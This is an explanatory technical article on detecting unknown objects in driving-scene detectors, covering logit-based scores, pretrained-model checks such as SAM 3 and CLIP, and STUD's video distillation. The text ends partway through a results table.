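# Detecting unknown objects in driving scenes: distillation from video and activation-based detectors

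## Unknown objects on the road and how a detector treats them

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The labels come from a fixed list that the builder chose before training. Much of the research on driving uses BDD100K, a large set of US driving videos, and a typical list for it has eight classes: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Roads also contain objects that are not on the list, such as deer, traffic cones and fallen cargo. Unknown-object detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) object detection, means recognising that an object belongs to none of the listed classes and reporting it as unknown.

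One way a detector that cannot recognise unknown objects can fail is by drawing a box around a deer and giving it a label from its list of known classes. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, show a deer labelled as a pedestrian with high confidence. In an older example, from *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020), a detector with 20 everyday classes labelled an elephant as a cow with a confidence of 0.96. The problem persists in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), where a detector of the same type labelled a giraffe as a horse, also with a confidence of 0.96.

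The other failure is that the detector draws no box, which makes the deer an ignored object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) ran a detector trained on BDD100K over two sets of general photographs meant to contain only unknown objects. The detector drew no box in 45% of the images from one set and 59% from the other. These photographs aren't road scenes, so the percentages don't carry over to a motorway, but a test on road scenes went no better. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained only on known street classes and counted any box on an obstacle as a find, whatever its label. On RoadObstacle, a test set of mostly small objects lying on the road, the detector found 142 of 557 obstacles.

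Ignoring an unknown object is arguably worse than mislabeling it. When a detector draws no box around a deer, the rest of the driving software has nothing to act on, while even the wrong label "pedestrian" marks an obstacle in the right place. Montoya and colleagues found that detectors more often mislabel unknown objects that resemble a known class and more often ignore those that don't.

### One image through a two-stage detector

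Most work on unknown objects builds on the two-stage detector *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region.

When a detector processes a frame with three cars and a deer, its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a feature map. This is a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of activations, the numbers that the network's units output for this image. In the original design, a frame of 1000 by 600 pixels gives about 60 by 40 cells. At each cell, a small network evaluates nine reference rectangles, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of about 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and a correction to the rectangle's position and size. The detector then removes near-duplicates and keeps the best-scoring rectangles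 as proposals, up to 300 in the original tests. If no proposal covers the deer, the later stages cannot detect it.

The second stage comes from an earlier detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). For each proposal, this stage takes the matching window of the feature map, pools it to a small fixed grid (7 by 7 cells, for instance) and passes the result through further layers. These layers produce a feature vector, the list of activations that represents the box. In Du and colleagues' detector, the vector has 1,024 entries. A final layer turns it into logits, the raw class scores, with one for each known class and one for "background", so eight known classes give nine logits. A parallel layer adjusts the edges of the box.

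The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the nine probabilities add up to 1. If the deer's logit for pedestrian is 4 and the other eight are 0, the probability of pedestrian is 0.87. Lowering all nine logits by five leaves it at 0.87, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. High confidence therefore means that "pedestrian" scored well above the other eight classes, but the deer may still be a poor match for a pedestrian.

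Finally, the detector discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold and removes duplicates. Lee and colleagues used images of known objects to set this threshold, at 0.4006 for their BDD100K detector. Dhamija and colleagues point out that detectors of this type use the probability of each known class independently, without checking whether background scored higher. With a threshold of 0.4, a box that scores 0.45 for pedestrian and 0.50 for background is kept as a pedestrian.

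The detector can therefore miss the deer either because it proposes no region for it or because it scores that region below the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some objects missed for the second reason but also produces more spurious boxes. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the separate proposal step but have the same problem. The early YOLO versions had an objectness score that was supposed to indicate a *known* object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown objects.

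### Why training turns unlabelled objects into background

Annotators label only the known objects in training images. Du and colleagues point to billboards, traffic cones, overbridges and street lights that are clearly visible in BDD100K but unlabeled. The training procedure treats unlabeled areas as containing no objects.

It does so through a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU), the area two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. In Faster R-CNN an anchor with an IoU above 0.7 with some labelled box counts as an object, and an anchor below 0.3 with all of them counts as "not an object". An anchor that fits a cone perfectly usually overlaps no labelled box, so each time it enters the training sample it pushes the objectness of cones down. The second stage repeats the pattern. Proposals with an IoU of at least 0.5 take the class of the labelled box,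 and poorer matches serve as examples of background. (Girshick drew these from the range between 0.1 and 0.5, so under that recipe a cone standing well clear of any car affected only the first stage.)

*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) gives an idea of how much detection suffers when training treats unlabelled objects as background. In its experiment, Mask R-CNN, a Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, was trained on 20 classes of everyday objects and tested on 60 others. Average recall, roughly the share of objects found with up to 100 boxes per image, was 10.9%. It rose to 18.0% when the background examples came mostly from inside labelled boxes, where unlabelled objects are less likely. The paper's full method reached 30.8%. It pastes the labelled objects onto an enlarged piece of the same image, so that hardly anything unlabelled remains. Because the full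 method changes several things at once, the 18.0% result is clearer evidence that the background examples lower recall.

This training teaches the detector to reject unknown objects only if they appeared in the training images, so it can still mislabel the rest. Dhamija and colleagues argue that no dataset can sample the endless variety of other object classes, so a builder cannot count on the detector to reject them. For example, training lowers the score of a cone that appears unlabelled in thousands of frames, but if no deer ever appears, a deer's score depends on how closely it resembles the known classes.

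### What counts as unknown

Whether an object is known depends on the detector's label list. A known object, or in-distribution (ID) object, belongs to a class the detector learned to recognise, and an unknown object belongs to any other class. Cones and deer are both unknown to the eight-class detector, although cones were in its training images and deer perhaps were not. Some authors keep these two groups apart, since a method may do well on one and badly on the other. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticised existing test protocols for mixing them. The label list can also change while the videos stay the same. For example, a traffic sign is unknown to the eight-class detector of Du and colleagues but known to the BDD100K detector that Lee and colleagues use.

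Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that detecting *any* unknown object is an ill-posed task, because nobody can specify in advance what the detector should find. For example, they ask whether a car's tyres are objects. They distinguish this task from the more modest one of detecting known objects without interference from unknown ones. They propose looking for unknowns only within a broader category, for example traffic signs of a type missing from the training data. For a car, "anything on the roadway that it should not hit" would be a more useful category than "any object", though some cases would still be open to dispute.

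New conditions differ from new classes. A car under snow or a cyclist in heavy rain may look unlike anything in the training images but still belongs to a known class. Dhamija and colleagues show that such conditions can also produce confident wrong labels. A detector should still label the snow-covered car as a car, so flagging it as unknown is a false alarm. Scores that measure unfamiliarity have no built-in way to distinguish new conditions from new classes, so a builder should test the two separately.

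The detector also has to make this decision for each box rather than for the whole image. The frame with the deer contains three ordinary cars, and the vehicle still needs their boxes and labels. An alarm for the whole frame would not give the driving software the location of the strange object. It would also be of little use in a city, where nearly every frame contains something not on the list.

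### The measures, with one example

Methods for this task typically score each box for familiarity. The system accepts boxes that score above an alarm threshold as known and flags the rest as unknown. This threshold is separate from the confidence threshold, which the detector applies earlier to select which boxes to keep.

FPR95 is the false positive rate of a detector whose alarm threshold is set to accept 95% of the boxes it draws on known objects. It measures the share of boxes on unknown objects that the detector wrongly accepts as known, so lower is better. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on known objects and 20 on unknown ones. If the threshold that accepts 95 of the known boxes also accepts 10 of the unknown ones, FPR95 is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

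"Positive" here means *known*. A false positive in FPR95 is an unknown object that the system accepted as known, which most engineers would call a missed alarm. A false alarm is a known object that the system flagged as unknown. The example has five false alarms, and the 95% rule fixes their share at 5% for every method on the data used to set the threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random known box scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example has 100 × 20 = 2,000 such pairs. The counts at the threshold determine the order of only half of them, with 950 pairs in the right order and 50 in the wrong one. An FPR95 of 50% is compatible with any AUROC from 47.5% to 97.5%, so it is worth asking for both numbers.

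Neither FPR95 nor AUROC accounts for ignored objects. Suppose the same scenes contained 50 unknown objects, and the 20 boxes covered 20 different ones. The detector would have ignored the other 30, but both scores would stay the same. Recall and precision provide the missing information. Recall is the share of the unknown objects present that the system found and flagged. Precision is the share of flagged boxes that contain an unknown object.

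| Measure | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5 flagged of 100 known boxes | 5% |
| FPR95 | 10 accepted of 20 unknown boxes | 50% |
| Recall of unknown objects | 10 flagged of 50 present | 20% |
| Unknown objects ignored | 30 without a box of 50 present | 60% |
| Precision of the alarm | 10 unknown of 15 flagged boxes | 67% |

In a table of recall and precision for unknown objects, "positive" means unknown rather than known, so a true positive is an unknown object that the system found.

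Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the confidence threshold moves from strict to lenient. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled object enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. The mean AP over all classes, called mAP, is the usual measure of how well a detector finds known objects. A builder should check that it does not fall when unknown-object detection is added. The public pretrained Faster R-CNN that Lee and colleagues use for BDD100K scores 31.24 on a strict version of mAP that averages over several IoU thresholds.

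The example makes the alarm look more reliable than it would with fewer unknown objects, because one box in six holds one. One of the tests by Lee and colleagues had 206,339 known boxes and 2,382 unknown ones, and their method had an FPR95 of 24.35%. At that threshold it flags about 1,800 unknown boxes and about 10,300 known ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Unknown objects are probably even rarer in ordinary driving.

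### What a builder has to choose

Methods for detecting unknown objects differ in where they intervene in the pipeline. The easiest is to compute a familiarity score from the trained network's logits, without changing the network. Retraining takes more effort and needs examples of unknown objects, which can come from the unlabelled parts of driving video or be generated as artificial feature vectors and images. A score can also use activations from earlier layers, but then someone has to choose the layer and set the alarm threshold.

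Improving the scores of a detector's existing boxes doesn't help it find a deer that has no box. To find the deer, the builder needs a detector trained to put boxes on objects outside its list of classes, a method that scores every pixel, or an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a text prompt names. Prompts are limited because, as Ilyas and colleagues note, nobody knows ahead of time what an unknown object will be. A camera usually films an obstacle for more than one frame, so the builder also has to decide whether to combine frames before raising an alarm. The builder then has to test the system on benchmarks that have flaws, and decide how the vehicle should respond to an alarm.

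## Scoring a box by how well it fits a known class

The easiest way to add unknown-object detection to a trained detector is to reuse the logits it already computes for every box. Surveys call scores computed this way classification-based. These methods are post-hoc, meaning they leave the detector's weights unchanged, so its mAP on known objects stays the same. They add only a few sums per box, and papers routinely report their scores as baselines. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put methods that rely on large pretrained models in a separate category, but the recent ones for boxes also test how well the contents of the box fit a known class.

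### Maximum softmax probability

The original baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It takes the highest class probability as the familiarity score. If fₖ is the logit of class k, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

MSP = maxₖ exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence but a fairly good way to rank images. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a hard-to-beat baseline.

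Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is easy to extend from whole images to boxes because a detector computes a separate set of logits for each box. Du and colleagues applied it to the detector's classification branch. However, a detector discards low-confidence boxes before MSP scoring, and confidence is nearly the same number as MSP. The detector has therefore often already discarded the boxes around the unknown objects that would be easiest to flag with MSP.

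### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed a method called ODIN that changes the baseline in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = maxₖ exp(fₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Setting T to 1 gives MSP. At a temperature of 1,000, every exponential is close to 1, and for K classes the score is approximately (1/K) × (1 + (top logit − mean logit)/T). The ranking then depends on how far the top logit is above the mean, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest ones.

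ODIN also changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction of change that raises the top probability, and ε sets the step size. Liang and colleagues observed that this step can raise the score more for known images than for unknown ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The step also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass on the altered image.

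On small photographs, the gain was sometimes large. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, FPR95 on one set of unknown images fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a different network, trained on 100 classes, it fell only from 79.2% to 55.9% on another set. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each unknown set. Someone building a driving system has no such images of the unknown objects it will encounter, but Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little.

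In Du and colleagues' results for boxes, "ODIN" means temperature scaling alone. They kept T at 1,000 but set ε, the size of the input perturbation, to 0, on the grounds that a detector which crops regions from a feature map is not differentiable from end to end. The obstacle looks more practical than absolute, since training does send gradients through the cropped features into the backbone. But a separate perturbation for each box would need its own backward and forward pass, which is a lot of computation for a frame with 30 boxes.

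### The energy score and what softmax discards

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with the energy score. At a temperature of 1 it is

E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Higher energy means the input is less like the known classes. A hypothetical detector with three classes and two boxes, one on a car and one on a deer, shows how this differs from softmax. Each of the deer's logits is exactly 3 lower than the car's logit for the same class.

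| Box | Logits | MSP | ODIN score, T = 1,000, ε = 0 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 0.3343 | −5.02 |
| Deer | (2, −2, −3) | 0.976 | 0.3343 | −2.02 |

MSP cannot separate the two boxes, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and those are the same for both boxes. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the differences still match after all the logits are divided by T. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits, so with an alarm threshold at −4, the detector would accept the car and flag the deer.

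Liu and colleagues show the connection with one line of algebra:

log MSP = E + top logit

Adding the energy and the top logit gives −5.02 + 5 for the car and −2.02 + 2 for the deer, so both come to about −0.02. Known inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the evidence that either would provide alone.

The paper's real example is similar to the invented one. A photograph of a known class and a picture of a house number, which was unknown to the network, had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, the average FPR95 fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy. However, energy had a lower AUROC than MSP on textures (85.22% against 88.50%) and a slightly lower one on house numbers.

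Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects the probability density of the inputs, with rare inputs receiving high energy. Ordinary training only weakly supports this. The training loss uses softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all the logits of an image leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore depends on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. Known objects usually have lower energy because training pushes up the logit of the correct class, but this isn't guaranteed.

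Du and colleagues compute a box's logits from its feature vector and sum over the known classes to get the box's energy. Leaving out the background logit makes sense, because a high background logit would lower the energy and make the box look more familiar.

All three scores are much weaker on boxes than the best results on whole images suggest. In 2026, Lee and colleagues reran them on a BDD100K detector, using unknown objects from MS-COCO, a collection of general photographs. FPR95 was 81% for MSP, 63% for ODIN and 60% for energy. The false alarms were also spread very unevenly across the known boxes. When Lee and colleagues grouped these boxes by size and by whether they touched the image border, a threshold that flagged 5% of them overall flagged 46% of the worst group with MSP, 61% with ODIN and 53% with energy.

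A builder should also check how the detector produces its class scores. Some detectors pass each logit through a separate sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1 without comparing it with the other classes. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that doesn't use proposals, does this, so Lee and colleagues left MSP and energy out of their tests on it. A sigmoid does preserve the level that softmax discards. It would turn the top logits in the example into 0.993 for the car and 0.881 for the deer, although a detector trained with sigmoids would learn different logits.

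### Why an unknown object can have large logits

The energy score works only if unknown objects have low logits, and nothing in training ensures this. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the entries in the feature vector:

fₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the feature vector of the box, wₖ holds the learned weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. Suppose some activations respond to thin legs and others to an upright shape at the roadside. Both would help distinguish pedestrians from cars and trucks, so training would give them large weights for "pedestrian". A deer could produce many of the same activations. If no deer appeared in the training images, no training step lowered a deer's pedestrian logit.

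Both scores also depend on the length of the feature vector. If every activation for the deer doubles, its logits double (ignoring the constants), from (2, −2, −3) to (4, −4, −6). MSP rises from 0.976 to 0.9996 and energy falls from −2.02 to −4.00. The deer now appears more familiar by both scores, even though the detector has had no more training on deer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high far from the training data, and this example shows how the energy score can fail in the same way.

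The logits may also contain little information about whether an object is unknown. A network that only has to separate eight classes can discard the details that distinguish a deer from a pedestrian, and no formula applied to the logits can recover them. One remedy is to get the missing information from a model trained on far more than driving images.

### Checking the label with SAM 3

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, September 2026) takes this approach using SAM 3, a large pretrained model from Meta that finds every object in an image matching a short text prompt. Suppose that, in the frame with three cars and a deer, the detector labels the deer as a pedestrian.

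1. The detector processes the frame as usual and returns four boxes, three with the label "car" and one with the label "pedestrian".
2. The method collects the distinct labels, here "car" and "pedestrian", and looks up a stored text embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the prompt, and SAM 3's text encoder computes these once in advance.
3. SAM 3's image encoder processes the frame once. Its detection stage then looks for cars and for pedestrians, and returns boxes with a confidence for each.
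4. For each of the detector's four boxes, the method selects the SAM 3 boxes for the same label that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.2.
5. If at least one of the selected boxes reaches a set confidence, the detector's box counts as known. Otherwise the method flags it as unknown.

SAM 3 should find the three cars in the same places as the detector, but no pedestrian where the deer stands. The method then flags the deer. This works even if SAM 3 can't recognise a deer, as long as it doesn't mistake one for a pedestrian. Nobody has to retrain either model or supply examples of unknown objects.

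For the driving test, Görnhardt and colleagues used a Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K. FPR95 was 4.55% with unknown objects from MS-COCO and 5.00% with unknown objects from OpenImages, another collection of general photographs, and AUROC was above 98% on both. These figures come from the first 200 BDD100K images and 400 images from each of the other sets. On the full sets, FPR95 was similar, at 5.25% and 3.26%.

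The test is easier than real driving in one important respect, because no image in it contains both known and unknown objects. Görnhardt and colleagues got even better figures, 1.99% and 0.71%, when they dropped the overlap requirement. Without it, the method can accept the label "car" for a deer if there is a car anywhere in the frame. That would be a serious mistake in a BDD100K frame, but this test never penalises it.

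They therefore ran a harder test on MS-COCO photographs with known and unknown objects in the same image, using a detector trained on everyday classes. The overlap requirement helped in this test, lowering FPR95 from 20.63% to 16.19%. The 16.19% is probably a better guide to performance in traffic than the 5% from the driving test, although the photographs aren't road scenes.

Object size also matters. On everyday photographs, FPR95 was 3.72% for large objects and 21.74% for small ones, which MS-COCO defines as covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. It was also higher in poor light, at 10.78% compared with 6.49%. Distant debris at dusk would be both small and poorly lit. FPR95 barely changed when boxes were made inaccurate by random shifts of up to a quarter of their width and height.

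Many of the method's alarms are not caused by unknown objects. At the threshold that flagged 5% of known boxes in the everyday test, 4.73 percentage points came from detector mistakes, either wrong labels, such as one known class taken for another, or boxes with no object in them. In the remaining 0.27 points, SAM 3 failed to confirm a real known object. An alarm therefore means that SAM 3 could not confirm the label. This is useful for catching errors of all kinds, but the vehicle may need to treat a truck labelled as a bus differently from a fallen ladder.

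The wording of the prompt can cause errors too. SAM 3 did not confirm an armchair under the prompt "chair", but confirmed a pineapple that the detector had labelled "potted plant". Görnhardt and colleagues suggest adding descriptive adjectives to the prompts. Driving classes such as "rider" might need this, since a rider could be on a bicycle or a horse.

On an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU, the check adds about 0.1 seconds per frame, on average, to the detector's own time. The image encoder takes 63.4 milliseconds. The detection stage takes another 36.0 milliseconds for one label and only 53.1 for three, because it can process several labels together. This average comes from general photographs, most of which produced at most one distinct label, so a city street with cars, pedestrians and bicycles would probably take somewhat longer.

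To limit checking time, Görnhardt and colleagues propose checking at most three labels per frame, those with the lowest average detector confidence, and accepting all other boxes as known. This caps the check at 116.5 milliseconds, with some loss of accuracy. It is risky in traffic because a deer confidently labeled "pedestrian" goes unchecked if three other labels have lower average confidence than "pedestrian".

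### Other checks with pretrained models

Three related methods use CLIP, a pretrained model with an image encoder and a text encoder, to compare the box with a class. CLIP is trained to produce similar embeddings for an image and a text that describes it, so the similarity between two embeddings indicates how well the image and text match.

*RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two CLIP image encoders, one for a crop of the box and one for the whole image, and averages their outputs. It then compares the average with a text such as "a photo of a car" for each known class and takes the highest similarity as the familiarity score. Zhang and colleagues found that the plain maximum separated known from unknown objects better than a softmax over the similarities. This fits the car and deer example, where softmax discarded the overall level.

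RUNA needs some training. Zhang and colleagues adjust one layer after the crop's encoder, using ten labelled boxes from each known class. Unlike SAM3-O2D2, RUNA accepts a box that fits *any* known class, so it can fail to flag a truck that the detector has labelled as a bus.

On BDD100K, RUNA had an FPR95 of 16.85% with MS-COCO and 9.95% with OpenImages. Zhang and colleagues also tested its parts separately. Before any tuning, the whole image alone did much better on MS-COCO than the crop alone, with an FPR95 of 39.24% compared with 62.17%. A likely explanation is that the known objects come from driving scenes and the unknown ones from general photographs, so the background helps distinguish them. When the known objects also came from general photographs, the gap almost disappeared, with 52.49% for the whole image and 55.26% for the crop. RUNA would lose this advantage with a deer on a BDD100K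 road, because the deer would have the same background as the cars around it.

*UNI-OOD*, which Li, Motamedi and colleagues presented at CVPR 2026, separates the object from its surroundings more explicitly. According to Görnhardt and colleagues, it uses two pairs of CLIP image and text encoders, one for the object and one for the background, and combines their features into a score. Like RUNA, it needs a few labelled examples for tuning. Its FPR95 on BDD100K was 11.32% with MS-COCO and 3.68% with OpenImages. The OpenImages result is lower than SAM3-O2D2's 5.00%.

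Class-conditioned inpainting (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, WACV 2026) needs no tuning. A diffusion model, which generates images from text, repaints the inside of the box as an object of the predicted class. If the detector has mistaken a deer for a pedestrian, the model paints a pedestrian in its place. CLIP then measures how similar the original and repainted objects are to each other and to the text. Repainting should change the object much more when the predicted class is wrong, as with the deer, than when it is right.

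This test is appealing but slow and unreliable. Görnhardt and colleagues measured 0.48 seconds per frame at its fastest setting, which uses five diffusion steps, but its best results need 20. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of predicted classes. Its FPR95 was 26.03% on the small BDD100K test with MS-COCO, but 57.91% on the full sets. For small objects in everyday photographs, its AUROC was 51.09%, close to chance.

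| Method | What it checks | Labelled boxes for tuning | FPR95 on BDD100K, MS-COCO / OpenImages | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3-O2D2 | SAM 3 finds the predicted class in the same place | None | 4.55% / 5.00% | About 0.1 s per frame |
| RUNA | Crop and whole image resemble any known class | 10 per class | 16.85% / 9.95% | 84 ms for one image, 410 ms for ten, for the crop encoder alone |
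| UNI-OOD | Object and background features fit the known classes | A few per class | 11.32% / 3.68% | No time given by Görnhardt and colleagues |
| Class-conditioned inpainting | Object survives repainting as its predicted class | None | 26.03% / 23.33% | At least 0.48 s per frame |

The accuracy figures are only roughly comparable, because RUNA's come from a Faster R-CNN, while those for SAM3-O2D2 and inpainting come from a Deformable DETR and the small image sets. The runtimes differ in what they include, but they show how each method scales. RUNA encodes a new crop for every box, which becomes slow in a crowded street. SAM3-O2D2 encodes the frame once and then does a little more work for each distinct label, so 20 cars take about as long as one.

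### Objects without a box

All the methods in this section, from MSP to SAM3-O2D2, score only boxes that the detector has already drawn, so even a perfect method would miss every object the detector left unboxed. In the RoadObstacle test by Ilyas and colleagues, that was about three quarters of the obstacles.

In the tests by Görnhardt and colleagues, the detectors produced no boxes in 37% to 76% of the images in the unknown sets, depending on the detector and the set. SAM3-O2D2 had no boxes to check in those images, so they did not affect its FPR95.

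Lowering the detector's confidence threshold could recover some of these objects, but it would also give SAM3-O2D2 spurious boxes on shadows or patches of road. SAM 3 would correctly find no car or pedestrian in those boxes, so the method would report each one as an unknown object. Using SAM 3 as an open-vocabulary detector, with prompts such as "deer" or "debris", would remove the need for a box from the detector, but only for objects that someone had thought to name.

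## Training on unknown objects distilled from video

Scores computed from an already trained detector depend on what information training happened to encode in its logits. A builder who can retrain the detector can include examples of unknown objects, so that it learns to assign them high energy. Collecting and labelling such examples is expensive, but driving video contains unlabelled cones, billboards and street lights that can serve as examples at no cost.

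Du and colleagues use this supply in a method called Spatial-Temporal Unknown Distillation (STUD). They borrow "distillation" from chemistry, where it means separating substances from a mixture. Here the mixture is a video of known and unknown objects, and the product is a set of feature vectors that represent the unknown ones. STUD uses video only during training, and the finished detector scores single frames.

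### How STUD builds an unknown object

STUD trains a Faster R-CNN from scratch and builds one artificial unknown object for every known object in a training frame, called the key frame. Suppose the key frame contains a car.

1. STUD picks three reference frames at random from the same video, at most nine frames before or after the key frame.
2. The detector processes the reference frames, and STUD collects the proposals whose objectness exceeds a threshold.
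3. In each reference frame separately, STUD ranks these proposals by energy and keeps those between the 40th and the 60th percentile. If 100 proposals per frame passed the objectness threshold, 20 per frame remain, or 60 in all.
4. A small encoder, with two convolutional layers and average pooling, compresses the features of the car and of each remaining candidate. STUD then computes the squared distance between the car and each candidate.
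5. STUD turns the distances into weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for candidates less like the car.
6. The weighted average of the candidates' original features, before the encoder, is the distilled unknown object.

If ĥ stands for encoded features, h for the original ones and j for a candidate, the last three steps are

sⱼ = ‖ĥ(car) − ĥⱼ‖²

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

o = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

The energy filter in step 3 is meant to remove two kinds of unsuitable proposal. Those with the lowest energy probably show known objects, and training the detector to reject them would conflict with training it to recognize known objects. Those with the highest energy are probably plain background, such as sky, which the detector would quickly learn to reject without getting better at harder cases.

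The table works through steps 4 to 6 for three candidates with invented features of only two entries each.

| Candidate | Squared distance to the car | Exponential | Weight | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | (4, 0) |
| Street light | 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | (0, 2) |
| Billboard | 2 | 7.39 | 0.63 | (1, 3) |

The distilled object is (1.19, 2.35). It is mostly billboard, with some street light and a little cone.

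The exponential makes the weights sensitive to the scale of the encoder's output. If the encoder produced numbers twice as large, the squared distances would be 2, 4 and 8, and the billboard's weight would rise from 0.63 to 0.98. The weighted average would then be almost a copy of the farthest candidate. With much smaller distances, it would be close to a plain mean of all the candidates. Anyone reimplementing STUD should therefore log the weights during training.

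STUD uses video only to get more views of roughly the same stretch of road. Despite the word "temporal" in its name, it doesn't track objects from frame to frame or use their motion.

### The logistic loss on energy

The distilled objects enter training through an extra term in the loss:

L = L_det + β · L_unc

Here L_det is the usual detection loss, L_unc penalises wrong energies, and β is the weight of L_unc, set to 0.05 for BDD100K. L_unc first appeared in *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a method that trains on synthetic feature vectors. It trains the detector to give known objects an energy below zero and unknown objects an energy above zero. The loss uses a smooth version of the count of objects on the wrong side of zero, because the count itself would give no gradient for training.

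STUD first converts the energy E of an object into a probability that the object is known:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(θE))

The detector learns the weight θ, which sets how sharply p changes around zero. The loss is the average of −log p over known objects plus the average of −log(1 − p) over distilled unknown objects.

In the energy example, the car has an energy of −5.02 and the deer has −2.02. With θ = 1, the car has p = 0.993 and adds only 0.007 to the loss, while a distilled object with the deer's energy has p = 0.88 and adds 2.15. At this point, training therefore reduces the loss almost entirely by raising the unknown object's energy, which means lowering its logits, especially the highest one.

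Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free, whereas the logistic loss fixes it relative to zero.

A made-up example shows how the decision boundary moves. The detector has one known class, "car", and two activations. The first responds to any compact shape at road level, and the second responds to wheels. A car produces activations of (4, 4) and a deer (5, 1). With one class, the energy is minus the logit, and the boundary lies where the logit is zero. Before the extra training, the detector uses only the first activation, so the "car" logit is 4 for the car and 5 for the deer.

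Suppose the training data now also includes a distilled unknown object at (4, 0), perhaps a roadside bin. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the unknown object's vector from the weights and adds a multiple of the car's vector. The first activation loses influence because both objects share it, while the second gains influence. The table shows the outcome if the boundary settles midway between the two objects, with a logit of 3 for the car and −3 for the unknown object. The last row replaces the bin with a patch of sky at (0, 0).

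| Unknown object in training | Logit for "car" | Energy of car | Energy of deer | Probability that the deer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first activation | −4 | −5 | 0.99 |
| Bin at (4, 0) | 1.5 × second − 3 | −3 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Sky at (0, 0) | 0.75 × (first + second) − 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 0.82 |

Training on the bin teaches the detector to check for wheels, so it classifies the deer as unknown. The patch of sky differs from the car in both activations, so the detector can reject it without learning which activation matters, and it still classifies the deer as a car. STUD's filter is meant to select objects like the bin.

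At test time, the detector computes p for each box and accepts the box as known if p is at least γ. The builder sets γ so that the detector accepts, for example, 95% of the boxes on known objects. Because p falls as energy rises (for a positive θ), this rule is equivalent to a threshold on the energy. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it accepts boxes with an energy of −2.20 or lower. FPR95 and AUROC would therefore be identical for p and energy on the same trained network. Any improvement comes from the changed logits, and the detector needs no more computation at run time than the energy score does.

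### Results with BDD100K

For the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on 273,406 frames from BDD100K, with eight known classes. The unknown objects came from 1,914 images in MS-COCO and 2,100 in nuImages, a set of images from driving cameras. All methods used the same training data for known objects and the same number of passes through it.

In the table, FPR95 and AUROC are percentages, and the hours are training time on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

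| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, nuImages | Hours | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.11 | 66.32 | 93.98 | 59.21 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| ODIN | 80.32 | 68.49 | 87.75 | 66.51 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| Energy score | 78.36 | 73.75 | 86.02 | 67.08 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.06 | 79.95 | 79.02 | 68.94 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
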